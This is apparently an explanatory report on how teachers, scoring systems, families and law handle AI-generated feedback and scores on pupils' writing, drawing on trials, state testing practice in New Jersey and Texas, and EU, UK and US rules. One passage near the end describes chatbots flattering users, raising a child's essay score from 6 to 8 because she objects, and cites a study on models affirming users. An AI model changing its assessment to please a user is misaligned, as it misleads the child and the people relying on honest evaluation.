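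For each rubric item, the program highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and drafted a comment. The box for the final comment stayed empty until the assistant inserted the draft or wrote her own, so no AI comment could reach a student by default. About half the class got feedback from assistants using the program on the first assignment, and the other half did on the second. On each assignment, the other students got comments that assistants wrote without AI.

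Students whose assistants had AI help wrote better revisions, by 0.50 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points on the rubric. They did no better on a quiz about the same material after handing in the revision. With the AI, the assistants gave more comments in about the same time per essay. GPT-4o both drafted the AI comments and scored the revisions, so part of the gain may reflect what that model scores highly.

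The trial therefore shows that assistants gave more useful feedback with AI than without it, at least for revising. It can't show how much their checking improved the AI's comments, because no group of students got those comments unchecked.

#### What an agreement rate leaves out

The assistants kept 88.7% of the program's judgements about whether an essay met a requirement and reversed 11.3%. Figures like these don't prove that the software is accurate or that people are checking it, though a company could present them as proof of both.

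Suppose a program makes 1,000 judgements and 150 of them are wrong. Three invented reviewers check them all.

| Reviewer | Wrong judgements reversed | Right judgements reversed | Agreement with the program | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 105 | 5 | 89% | 50 |
| Reverses 110 at random | 17 | 93 | 89% | 226 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 150 |

The first two reviewers have the same agreement rate, but one removes two-thirds of the errors and the other adds to them. The reviewer who does nothing has the highest agreement rate. To tell these reviewers apart, a school needs someone to mark some of the same work without seeing the program's judgements.

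The Michigan researchers had an expert score 60 essays, making 35 judgements on each. A scorer that worked like FeedbackWriter matched the expert 84.6% of the time, so by the expert's standard it was wrong 15.4% of the time. The assistants reversed only 11.3% of FeedbackWriter's judgements. If the 60 essays were typical and every reversal was correct, the assistants missed about a quarter of the program's errors. Some reversals were probably mistaken, in which case the assistants missed more. The expert may also have read the rubric more strictly than the assistants did.

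The number of reversals is also hard to interpret because it would fall if assistants checked less. Assistants reversed an average of 4.7 judgements per first draft on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second. The researchers credit clearer rubrics, and they are probably right, since the assistants using the AI on the second assignment were new to it and had had little time to become complacent.

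#### Errors that give no reason to look

The assistants said the program tended to be too strict, and that they could easily correct it when it wrongly reported something missing. They had more trouble when it wrongly reported that a requirement was met. One said, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

This seems to contradict the Greek experiment, in which the AI label made teachers worse at correcting harsh scores, but the studies differ in two ways. First, the reviewers had different tasks. If the program reports that the girl's essay on school start times has no evidence, her teacher can look for some and find it, but if the program approves the evidence, the teacher has no particular reason to go back to the essay. The Greek teachers didn't need to search because they had a list of right answers. Second, the Greek researchers measured how well teachers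 checked, while the Michigan assistants described their own checking and may have misjudged how careful they were.

The assistants also worked in unusually good conditions. They had earned top grades in the course, trained for a semester in giving feedback and met weekly to agree on standards. They told the researchers that they made their own judgement before looking at the program's. A teacher who does the same is less likely to be swayed by a suggested score, but she has to read the essay properly first, and many schools hope AI will save teachers that work.

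### Nineteen teachers in Washington State

Nineteen of the teachers in the Colleague AI trial tested its grading on 936 pieces of pupils' work, and Tian and colleagues recorded the problems the teachers noticed. One teacher had set an assessment out of 10 points and found that the software had scored some pupils out of 20. Another complained that it took points off for things not in the rubric and used standards beyond the pupils' current level.

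A teacher can see at a glance that a piece has wrongly been scored out of 20. She has to check the deductions against the rubric to find one that doesn't belong, and she has to know what the class has covered to see that a standard is too high. An outside marker would find the first two errors but probably not the third. The teachers volunteered for the trial, and the researchers relied mainly on the teachers' reports and the platform's logs, so nobody knows how many errors the teachers missed.

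Reviewing the software's feedback saved these teachers time only if they could accept most of it. A maths teacher said the comments had to match the teacher's own response to the work: "Otherwise I have to re-do it anyway." A tenth-grade English teacher pasted the software's feedback into its chat and asked for one paragraph "in teacher voice". This makes a comment sound more personal but no more accurate, and a pupil might think her teacher had read her work closely.

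Teacher review matters to pupils for reasons besides accuracy. When a science teacher asked eleventh-graders whether AI could grade all their work, they all said no. They wanted the teacher to see "their jokes and emotions", although they liked the idea of using AI to check work before handing it in. The teacher thought the AI's comments were better than his or her own. If a teacher only checked the AI's comments quickly for errors, these pupils would not get what they wanted.

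### Lessons that contain no obvious error

Teachers can also teach worse lessons with AI material even when they see it first and can change it freely. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a randomised trial in a chain of Turkish schools. According to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, the trial covered fourteen middle and secondary schools and gave some teachers a tool based on GPT-4o. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that it involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks in spring 2025.

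Pupils whose teachers had the tool were less motivated by the subject itself, by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. These pupils also found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Average exam results did not change, but pupils of lower-performing teachers got worse results and were less confident. The researchers identified these teachers by their pupils' earlier marks, so some may have been good teachers with weaker classes.

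Teachers used the tool mainly to prepare lecture notes, assignments and exams, so the trial provides little evidence about comments on children's work. The comparison group could also use other AI tools. Nobody observed the lessons or analysed the materials, so the cause of the fall is unknown. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revised the AI's output, while weaker ones used it unchanged.

If Sungu is right, checking for errors would not have been enough. A teacher who looks only for mistakes will approve a dull worksheet if every line is correct, and will also approve an accurate essay comment that gives the child nothing to do.

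### One hour or six

A teacher with four classes of 30 gets 120 essays at a time. Checking the software's output takes her six hours at three minutes an essay, or one hour at 30 seconds. The expert in the Michigan trial spent more than 13 hours on 60 essays, an average of more than 13 minutes each. At that rate, 120 essays would take more than 26 hours.

| Time per essay | Time for 120 essays | What she can check |
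|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 hour | Whether the comment sounds sensible |
| 3 minutes | 6 hours | Whether the comment fits the essay |
| 13 minutes | 26 hours | Every item in a long rubric |

Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a student's 300-word essay on school start times takes about 75 seconds. A teacher who spends half a minute on the review can read the AI's comment but not the whole essay. She will catch a rude remark or a score out of 20. If the comment tells the student to add a source when the third paragraph already cites one, the teacher will probably miss the error.

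At three minutes an essay, a teacher can review the feedback on all 120 essays in six hours, whereas marking them at ten minutes each would take 20. But few teachers have six free hours whenever a set of essays comes in. If a school promises review without giving teachers time for it, they will tend to spend 30 seconds on each essay instead.

A teacher with only one hour could instead read 20 of the essays properly. If 12 of the 120 have a serious error and she picks at random, she can expect to find two. She would do better if the software could flag the essays it was likely to have got wrong.

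### Sending the doubtful answers to people

Routing means sending only some of the software's outputs, usually the doubtful ones, to a person. The software gives each score a confidence value, often between 0 and 1. A person marks every answer whose confidence value is below a chosen threshold, and the other answers keep the software's score.

New Jersey planned to score the writing in its 2026 tests with an engine that flags "unusual" or "borderline" responses for human review, according to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. Cambium, the company that runs the tests, assumed in its proposal that 25% of responses would go to trained scorers. The previous year, about 90% of pupils' essays had only a machine score.

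The people who mark the flagged answers work for a contractor and don't know the children. They can compare an essay with the scoring guide, but they can't notice, as the teacher in Massachusetts did, that a score is odd for a particular child. A wrong score also matters more than it would in class, because the writing test has only one extended task, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

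#### How far to trust the confidence value

Routing low-confidence scores to teachers works only if those scores are more likely to be wrong. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) explains the ideal, called calibration, in which 80% of the scores with a confidence of 0.8 are right. If only 60% are right, a school that trusts the confidence figure will let through 40 errors in every 100 such scores instead of the 20 it expected.

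A program can get a confidence value from a language model by calculating it from the probabilities inside the model, scoring the same answer several times and checking how often the scores agree, or asking the model how sure it is. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* found that asking worked better than repeated scoring in all six of its tests. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) cites a larger comparison in which measures taken from inside the model worked better than asking, but that comparison used very small models.

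A school or testing company also has to choose the threshold. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system whose developers tried thresholds on a set of answers and picked one that kept the machine's errors within a limit. A threshold chosen this way may no longer keep errors within that limit when the questions or the pupils change.

Careful routing can leave people with a lot of marking. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) adjusted a model's confidence to match its real accuracy and tested it on three collections of short answers. The model could score 35–65% of the answers at about the level of an expert, which left 35–65% for people. That is more than the quarter New Jersey planned for, although the state uses a different kind of engine. The model also learns from teachers' corrections, so if teachers are too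 tired to correct it properly, it could learn their mistakes.

#### When the software is sure and wrong

Suppose an engine scores 1,000 essays and gets 100 wrong. It sends the 250 essays it scored with the lowest confidence to people, who we optimistically assume correct every error they see.

| | Essays | Wrong at first | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, marked by people | 250 | 60 | 0 |
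| High confidence, machine score stands | 750 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |

People find 60 errors, while reading 250 essays at random would have found about 25, so routing is clearly the better use of their time. But review fails at the first condition for the other 40 children, because nobody will see their wrong scores unless someone complains. Marking the flagged essays more carefully would not help them.

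These errors may not fall evenly on children. An engine's confidence usually comes from the same training as its scores. If it was trained on hundreds of weak essays without a thesis, it may give a low score with high confidence to the girl's argument in the voice of a tired bus driver. A malfunction can also produce a score with no sign of low confidence. Massachusetts routes an essay onward if its engine cannot score it, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. That rule would not catch an essay to which the engine had given a zero.

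In Texas, people mark about a quarter of the written answers, and the Texas Education Agency says the state uses their scores to monitor its scoring engine. When the agency studied how answers were routed to people in the spring 2024 tests, it found that the engine did poorly on the answers it had flagged as low-confidence. That is a good sign, because it means the flags picked out answers that needed a person, but it isn't evidence of how well the engine scored the answers it did not flag.

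For those, a state needs people to mark a random sample of all the answers. Texas also did this, and every question met its criteria. But a fault that affects few children barely changes the average, as happened in Massachusetts.

New Jersey once had a method that could catch a machine's confident scoring errors. Jeffrey Hauger, a former head of testing for the state, told GovTech that from around 2016 a person and a machine each scored every piece of writing, and a second person read it if their scores were far apart. If the machine confidently gave a good essay a zero and the first person scored it well, a second person would have read it. The state later relied more on the machine alone because the older method needs a person to read everything.

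Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants a person to check the writing of every pupil who fails a machine-scored section. Essays would be selected for review based on the stakes for the child, regardless of how reliable the machine's score appears. This would catch harsh errors that cause a child to fail, but miss lenient ones that hide a child's need for help. The person should also mark the essay before seeing the machine's score. Even the Greek teachers, who knew exactly which answers were right, left about half of a harsh error in place on average.

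## What children and caregivers can see, question and change

Some wrong scores and bad comments get past every check at school, leaving only the child and her caregivers to notice. What they can do depends on whether they know that software was involved, can get an explanation, and can get the result changed. Each of these is of limited use without the others. A mother who knows that software scored her son's essay still can't tell whether the score is fair. If an explanation shows that it isn't, she needs someone with the authority to correct it.

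Where no law settles the matter, the three powers fall roughly like this:

| | Classroom tool | State test | Chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that AI was used | The teacher or school decides whether to tell the family | The state may announce it, but many families don't hear | The child knows, but her caregiver may not |
| Getting an explanation | The teacher can give one if she has read the work | The state and its contractor hold the details | The child can ask, but gets newly written text |
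| Getting the result changed | The teacher can change it | The state can, under its own rescoring rules | The child can ask for another score, which counts for nothing at school |

### What children think of AI feedback

Few studies have looked at this question, and most are small. In *'They want You to Read Their Work'*, Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers in England and held two online discussions with nine pupils aged 13 to 17. The teachers could try a demonstration tool that commented on younger children's spelling, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary. The pupils only heard a description of the tool, so they could only say what they expected of it. A member of school staff sat in the room while they talked, which may have made their answers more polite.

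The line in the title comes from a secondary school teacher, who thought pupils would stop caring about their work if they knew AI was marking it. One pupil agreed, saying it was demotivating to know that "no one's ever going to check it". Others saw advantages. One said that a teacher with 30 pieces to mark in a couple of days might rush, and that AI could be more thorough. The same pupil doubted that AI would know how someone learns "unless there was a way where you could tell it beforehand". Teachers can give AI a description of a child, but this can make its comments worse.

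A teacher's column, QOSHE's *When AI Provides Feedback on Student Work* (2026), describes asking American third-graders, aged 8 and 9, whether a teacher should be allowed to use generative AI to give feedback on their writing. Most of the children had never used it. One wrote that AI could make mistakes and "could write something not conected". Another asked why students shouldn't use it themselves if teachers do. The column quotes only these two notes and gives no tally, so it shows that children this young can reason about the question, but not what most of them think. Larger studies of primary pupils who have received AI comments are hard to find.

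Older students who have used automated marking seem more relaxed about it. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 American university students after a short programming exercise. On average, they preferred immediate feedback from software to later feedback from a person, but they were less keen on having the software mark their exams.

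### Is a child owed a reader?

The pupil who feared that nobody would check the work wanted a person to notice the effort. Better, more accurate software would not address that complaint.

One argument for having a person read children's writing is that schools require children to write and usually ask them to address somebody, such as a principal or a reader who needs persuading. Children respond by including jokes and things that have happened to them. If no person reads the result, the school has asked a child to address someone who isn't there. Teachers also learn from reading pupils' work. One secondary teacher told Doyle and colleagues that without it, "I would lose that kind of rapport".

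Many teachers can't read all of their pupils' work. Doyle and colleagues cite a 2019 government survey in which teachers in England spent an average of more than six hours a week on marking. One teacher they interviewed, who had over 120 Year 7 pupils, said, "I don't have the time to go through every single test". For those pupils, the alternative to an AI comment may be a tick or no feedback at all, which leaves them little to work with when they revise a draft.

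This reply shows that a teacher doesn't have to read everything, but not that she can stop reading altogether. A child has a weak claim to a human reader for twenty spelling corrections and a much stronger one for a story about her grandfather's funeral. Much also depends on how the saved time is used. The children gain if the teacher spends it reading a few pieces properly, but if the school gives her another class, they get AI comments in place of a human reader. Doyle and colleagues warn school leaders against filling the time with other tasks.

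A heavy workload doesn't justify leaving a child to guess who read her essay. She can't tell from the page, especially if the teacher had the software write "in teacher voice", as one teacher did in the Colleague AI trial. She also can't tell from a notice at the start of the year that "the school may use AI tools". The teacher can make it clear in a few seconds by adding a line such as "Software wrote this comment, and I have not read your essay yet."

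### How many families know

In a 2024 Common Sense Media survey of parents of American teenagers, 83% said their child's school had not communicated with families about generative AI. The figure is two years old, and the question was about AI in general. It would be more useful to ask parents whether they knew who or what had marked their child's last essay.

State tests have used machine scoring for much longer, but Julie Borst of Save Our Schools New Jersey, a group that opposes high-stakes testing, told GovTech that many "parents have no idea this is a thing". Official information for families doesn't always make it clear. On the New Jersey Department of Education's question-and-answer page about its new tests, the answer to "How will writing be scored?" describes the scoring guide but doesn't mention software, although officials had told reporters that software would score most of the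 writing.

### What makes an explanation useful

Orgill and colleagues' trial compared telling students that AI marked their work with also explaining how it did so. A randomly chosen group learned that the grader's developers had tested it on earlier students' answers, how accurate it had been on each question, and that it assessed overall meaning rather than particular words. On a scale from −2 to 2, these students rated its accuracy 0.90 on average, compared with 0.59 among those told only that AI was used, but they were no more willing to have it mark a test.

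The explanation therefore raised students' confidence in the grader, but none of them could learn from it whether their own answer had been graded wrongly. A child who wants to question a score needs a reason she can check against her work, such as "Evidence: 1 out of 4, because neither of your reasons has a source." If her second reason does have a source, she has found an error.

A completely accurate explanation can still fail this test. The maker of an older scoring engine could state exactly how many marks came from an essay's length and how many from its linking words, but that wouldn't tell the girl whether her argument was good. A language model will give a fluent reason for a score, but that reason may not be what produced it. If the reason refers to a particular sentence, though, she or her teacher can still check whether what it says about that sentence is true.

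Children will also question some errors much more often than others. Orgill and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and others (2023) deliberately put mistakes into an automatic grader. Students were less likely to notice a mistake when the grader accepted a wrong answer. Few families will appeal against a score that is too high, so a school that relies on complaints will seldom hear about those errors.

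### What a caregiver knows

Caregivers often have information that the software and the teacher lack. A caregiver may know that a child had a fever of 39°C when she wrote an essay, so one low score is weak evidence of how well she writes. A father who speaks French at home will recognise "close the light" as a direct translation, while the software may mark it as carelessness. He can tell the teacher, who can then explain the English phrase instead of asking for more proofreading.

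Caregivers also know how much help a child had. If a child's aunt wrote the last paragraph of her work, a program may credit the child with a "powerful conclusion", raise her level because of it and give her work she can't do. Parents have less reason to volunteer this than to mention an illness. Caregivers also see how a child reacts to feedback after school. A girl may shrug at a comment in class, then cry over it at home and write half as much the next time. Most of this information should go to the teacher, who can decide what to enter into the software.

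To judge whether a score is fair, a caregiver also needs to see the child's work, the rubric and the reason for the score. Suppose a father sees only "limited use of evidence" on a report about his daughter's essay on school start times. He reads the essay, finds three reasons and thinks the score is absurd, but the rubric asks for a source for each reason and she has given none. If he could see the rubric, he might help her find sources instead. If she had cited two sources and the reason given for the score was that she had none, he would have a good case to take to the teacher.

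Most caregivers would like the score to be higher, which biases their judgment. They also differ in how much time they have, how well they read the school's language and how comfortable they are arguing with a teacher. If a school finds its software's mistakes mainly through complaints, it will correct more mistakes for children whose parents complain.

### At home, with no teacher

A child who pastes her essay into a chatbot at home knows the feedback comes from AI, and she can ask for an explanation or another score. But the explanation is new text that fits the conversation, not a record of how the model produced the original feedback. If she objects to a score of 6, it may give her an 8 even though the essay hasn't changed.

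AI models' tendency to agree with adult users is well documented. According to QOSHE's summary of a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants rated the affirming replies as higher in quality and more trustworthy. The study was about personal conflicts, not essays, but a child who has just persuaded an AI to raise her essay score to an 8 has an obvious reason to trust the new score.

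Here the caregiver is the only person who can review anything, but she doesn't need to be a good writer. She can ask the child to show her the essay and the chat together, then pick one suggestion and ask what the child will change because of it. If the child can't answer, the comment probably wasn't much use. If the essay already contains a new paragraph that doesn't sound like the child, the software wrote it. Watching from a distance is harder, since the parental controls OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025 let parents set limits but not read their teenager's conversations.

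The law helps only a little when children get AI feedback at home. In the United States, companies need a parent's consent before they knowingly collect personal information online from a child under 13. The parent can then see that information and have it deleted, but has no right to better feedback on the child's work.

### What European law gives a family

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classes some uses of AI as "high-risk" and attaches duties to them. In education, the high-risk uses are deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes (including when the results guide what a pupil learns next), assessing what level of education someone should get, and monitoring for cheating during tests.

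Whether a feedback tool counts as high-risk depends on how its feedback is used. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives the example of a high-risk learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide end-of-term grades. A pronunciation tool whose corrections only the learner uses is not high-risk, nor is a language app that someone chooses to use in her own time. CyberScholar would probably not be high-risk if its comments only helped pupils to revise, but it probably would be if teachers were meant to use its ratings for grades. Tools that place pupils in beginner or advanced classes are high-risk, as are those that recommend a placement for children with special educational needs.

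The Commission also excludes homework plagiarism checkers from the category, because they do not monitor pupils during a test. By the same reasoning, the strictest rules may not apply to a detector that labels homework "AI-written", even though that label can harm a child more than a low mark can.

A company can't avoid the rules by promising that a teacher will check everything. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement is one of the legal requirements for a high-risk system and doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

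Most of those requirements have not taken effect. They were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the amended *Article 113* give the current dates.

| Rule | What it means for a child | Start date |
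|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in education | Schools may not use AI to infer her emotions from her face, voice or body, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Notice of contact with AI (Article 50) | A chatbot must make clear that it is not a person | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | She can ask what part AI played in an important decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
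| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | A trained person must be able to understand, question and override a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice of high-risk use (Article 26) | The school must tell her when such a system helps to make decisions about her | 2 December 2027 |

The ban matters for the newer tools that rate recorded talks. A program that inferred from a girl's voice that she was nervous would break it, but one that only counted how often she looked down at her notes probably would not.

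Article 50 covers a child who chats with a program, but not one whose teacher hands back an essay with an AI comment on it, because that child has had no direct contact with the software. Until December 2027, the Act doesn't require anyone to tell her that the comment came from AI. The oversight article requires reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the Greek experiment suggests that awareness alone won't do much to reduce it.

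Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies only when a school or authority uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Failing a leaving exam would presumably qualify, but a 2 out of 4 on a homework assignment would not. The Omnibus did not delay this article, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk education system don't apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether a family could use the right before then. Even after that date, older systems stay outside the Act unless their makers change the design significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

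Article 86 gives a right to an explanation but does not create an appeal, so a family would have to challenge a decision through the school's own procedure or another law. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively.

#### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, goes further in one respect. Article 22 generally forbids decisions made by software alone if they significantly affect someone. Where an exception rests on a contract or the person's consent, that person can have a human step in, give their view and contest the decision. The regulation's non-binding introductory text adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

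Schools can usually say that a teacher made the decision, but the strength of that argument depends on what the teacher did. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. If a teacher approves 120 machine scores at 30 seconds each, those scores might still count as automated decisions, but no court appears to have decided that question for schoolwork.

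Families can also ask for the underlying material. In *Nowak* (2017), a case brought by a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam, the same court held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, so the candidate can generally see them. Candidates can't use the right to correct personal data to change wrong answers, but they could use it if, for instance, the examiners had mixed up two papers. A zero caused by a malfunction is more like a mixed-up paper than a strict mark, so a parent might have a good argument for having it corrected.

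### England and the United States

England has the clearest rule against marking by AI alone, but this rule and the other safeguards described here cover only formal qualifications, not classwork such as a thirteen-year-old's essay. Ofqual, the exams regulator, stated in 2024 that an exam board using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its regulations. Under the exam boards' joint guidance, teachers may use AI when marking coursework, but a person must review the whole piece and decide the mark. Candidates who disagree with an exam result can ask for a review of the marking, usually through their school, and the mark can go down as well as up.

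The Department for Education's safety standards for generative AI products in schools cover issues such as harmful content, monitoring and privacy. In January 2026 the department extended them to include risks to children's thinking and emotional development. The department expects suppliers to have a way to handle safety complaints, but the standards don't give families the right to a new score. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made Britain's version of the GDPR rule on automated decisions looser than the EU's, though people can still ask for human intervention in a significant decision that software made alone.

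In the United States, the main federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, lets parents inspect their child's education records. Schools must respond to a request within 45 days, and the right passes to the student at 18. An AI comment or score that a school keeps in a form that identifies the child is probably part of those records, even if a company stores it for the school.

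Parents can also ask the school to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement to the file. However, this procedure is for mistakes in recording, such as a system showing 1 when the teacher gave 11, and parents can't use it to argue that an essay deserved 13. It is less clear whether they can use it to challenge a label such as "high risk", since a prediction may be recorded correctly and still mislead people who read it.

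State laws on AI in schools mostly require districts to write a policy. Tennessee passed such a law in 2024, and Ohio gave its districts until July 2026. Neither law gives a child the right to have a person mark her work, so her rights in class depend on her district's policy.

### A parent contests an essay score in New Jersey

Suppose an eleventh-grader in New Jersey took the state's new graduation test in March 2026 and scored 446 in English. The scale runs from 300 to 650 and the passing score is 450, so her label is "Not Yet Graduation Ready". Her essay got the lowest possible score for composition and one point above the lowest for conventions (grammar and spelling). Her mother has seen her write well for years and thinks something went wrong.

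The state board set the cut score on 5 August and districts got the results on 17 August, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026). Families could see the results online from 31 August, five months after the test.

The report shows the composition score beside the average for students who scored exactly 450. The mother can see from this that the essay was weaker than most at the cut score, but not what was wrong with it. For that, she would need to see the essay and the scoring guide. According to *New Jersey's New Adaptive Testing* (2025), by the children's advocacy group ACNJ, state law requires districts to tell parents how to access test answers and results, so she has grounds to ask.

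#### How much do four points matter?

A four-point gap may be real or due to luck, depending on the standard error. The state has not published one that she could use, so the two standard errors here are invented. If the standard error is 4 points, a girl whose true score is 450 would score 446 or less about 16% of the time. If it is 15 points, she would do so about 40% of the time.

A local news site, NJ21st, asked the state for this information under New Jersey's Open Public Records Act. The New Jersey Department of Education replied on 23 June (*NJDOE OPRA Request W253184*, 2026). It refused the request for standard errors, reliability figures and similar data, saying the data was "not yet available because it has not yet been calculated". It said it held no technical or validation reports. It rejected a request for records on how it checks that scores are accurate as too broad, and withheld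 its technical advisers' papers as internal deliberations. It did send the contractor's technical proposal.

Timing partly explains the answer about standard errors. Students had finished the last of the spring tests less than a month earlier, and the state had not yet set its cut scores. The more serious problem came in August. *New Test, New Rules* (NJ21st, 2026) reports that by then the board had adopted a cut score in English that 75.1% of students reached, but the public presentation still contained no reliability statistics or validity evidence. NJ21st had a new request pending. NJ Ed Report describes an earlier request that had produced documents about the studies the contractor proposed to do, but not the studies themselves.

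When the scores came out, the mother could not find out how uncertain her daughter's score was. The state may have had good figures by then, but she would have had to trust that it did.

#### Getting the score changed

New Jersey automatically has a second person rescore an essay if the student is within two points of the cut score and got the lowest possible score on both parts of the writing guide. This is a reasonable way to look for malfunctions that make a student fail, but it covers very few essays. The girl meets neither condition, because her 446 is four points from the cut and her conventions score is one point too high. A student whose total was 430 because the engine wrongly gave her essay the lowest scores would also be too far from the cut to qualify.

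In its questions and answers for families, the New Jersey Department of Education advises parents with questions to contact the teacher, counsellor or school administrators, who can "help explain the results". It does not describe rescoring at a parent's request, and these staff have no evident power to change a score.

Other states let districts pay to have a test rescored. California's fee is $165 per student, and the district pays nothing if the score goes up, according to CAASPP-ELPAC's *Fee-Based Services*. Texas charges $50 when a score doesn't rise, which is why Dallas limited the number of tests it sent back. A fee discourages requests that have little chance of success, but it also requires parents to persuade a district to risk the money, and poorer districts may refuse more often. If one in five requests in California succeeded, a district would pay $13,200 for every 100 it made.

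The girl in New Jersey can still graduate. She can retake the test in the autumn, with results due on 9 December, use a score from another approved test, or submit a portfolio of her work. These routes matter more to her than the disputed score, and the portfolio has the advantage that a person will look at her writing. But they leave her with extra work, and if the engine was at fault, nobody will learn that from her case. In Lowell, a teacher and a district official checked the child's essay against the scoring guide and took it to the state, which then found about 1,400 more.

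## Designs that keep AI feedback formative

Few families will contest a comment or a score, so most children depend on how their school and its software supplier set up the AI feedback beforehand. The main choices are what the child sees, what information the software receives about her, what the teacher does with the output and what the system stores.

### A nine-year-old's paragraph

Suppose a nine-year-old boy writes this about his grandmother's dog:

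> My grans dog Biscuit is the best dog. He ate my shoe. Then we went to the beach and he barked at the waves like they was burglars. Then we went home and I had chips.

Here are three invented comments on it.

| Version | Comment |
|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Level 2: Developing. You are an imaginative writer but careless with grammar. Add more detail and vary your sentences." |
| Formative draft | "Comparing the waves to burglars is an effective simile because it shows how fiercely Biscuit barked. What did he do when a wave reached him? Add one or two sentences about this, using powerful adjectives." |
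| After the teacher's edit | "Your burglar waves made me laugh! What did Biscuit do when one got him? Add a sentence to tell us." |

The formative draft leaves out the level because the boy can't use it to change anything, and once he has seen it he will want to know what his friends got. It also leaves out "imaginative" and "careless", which describe him rather than his paragraph. Instead, it points to the phrase that was imaginative, so he knows what to do again. "Add more detail" is correct but useless, because he could follow it by adding irrelevant details, such as what he had with his chips.

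The question directs the boy to the moment in the story where a reader most wants to know more, and leaves the writing to him. If the software had suggested that Biscuit ran off with his tail between his legs, the boy would probably have copied that. Learning Commons' *Withholding Answers*, the guide to an automatic check on feedback, allows a comment to name the kind of content missing but not to supply it.

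The teacher cuts the comment from 35 words to 20. She removes "simile" because her class hasn't learned the word, and the request for powerful adjectives because she knows it would get her "the massive, freezing, terrifying wave". She writes that the burglars made her laugh, which is true but would be false coming from software. She leaves "they was" and the missing apostrophe until the pupil edits the final version. Half the class makes the same mistakes, so she will teach the corrections to everyone.

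She also has to check that the comment fits the paragraph. In *Boundary Conditions for LLM-Generated Feedback in Primary Writing*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) had four English specialists rate feedback on 56 drafts by Australian Year 5 pupils, who are about ten years old. Each draft came with comments from a tutor and from GPT-4 Turbo, and the specialists didn't know which was which. Nine times for the AI and once for the tutors, they noted comments that were specific but wrong. One example was criticism of capital letters the child had used correctly.

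The specialists called the tutors' comments generic, with no examples, 24 times, compared with 12 times for the AI's. Tutors scored 3.14 out of 5 for helpfulness and the AI 2.71, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and newer ones probably misread children less often. Still, a teacher needs perhaps a minute to read this boy's 36 words and trim the comment, or half an hour for a class of 30.

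### What the child sees

#### Comments first, grades later

The simplest change is to show the child the comment without the score. The child then has no number to compare with a classmate's and more reason to read the advice, as Butler's comment-only pupils did. But people wrote those comments, and none of the school trials of AI feedback described earlier compared comments with and without a score. Liu and colleagues report that teachers and students in the Colleague AI trial valued comments far more than scores, which they saw as inconsistent or opaque.

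Hiding the numerical score achieves little if the feedback still conveys a grade, because children will read a red box or the words "developing use of evidence" as a mark.

A school that wants grades can save them for the final version. The teacher then has to set aside lesson time for revision. This approach fails if the software grades the final version within seconds and lets the child resubmit it, because the child can go back to trying for a higher grade.

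Banning words about ability takes very little effort, since a company can add an instruction such as "Comment on the writing, never on the writer" to every prompt. The benefit is uncertain because Li and Bates could not reproduce the harm from praising intelligence, but a sentence about the child still takes the place of one about her work. A simple filter for banned words would work poorly, because it would let through "This is great, for you" and block "Why is the giant so careless?", which is a good question about a story.

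#### One thing at a time

A child who gets twelve suggestions may act on only the easiest two, or on none. Writing Coach, a tool for grades 5 to 12 from the American education nonprofit Khan Academy, splits its feedback into thesis, evidence, structure and language. The child works through these in that order and revises after each one, according to Khan Academy's *What will my students see when completing a Writing Coach assignment?* In *Making Essay Practice Easier (and Feedback Better) with Writing Coach*, the product manager Sarah Robertson expects this to reduce overload and get more students to revise, but she gives no results.

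Some classroom evidence supports the idea. Liu and colleagues found that middle school students benefited from short replies and step-by-step guidance, while high school students could handle longer exchanges, though this finding rests largely on teachers' reports. In *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models*, Zhang and Luo (2026) describe a system that limits each comment to 120 words. They tested it on adults, and a 120-word comment would be more than three times as long as the paragraph about Biscuit.

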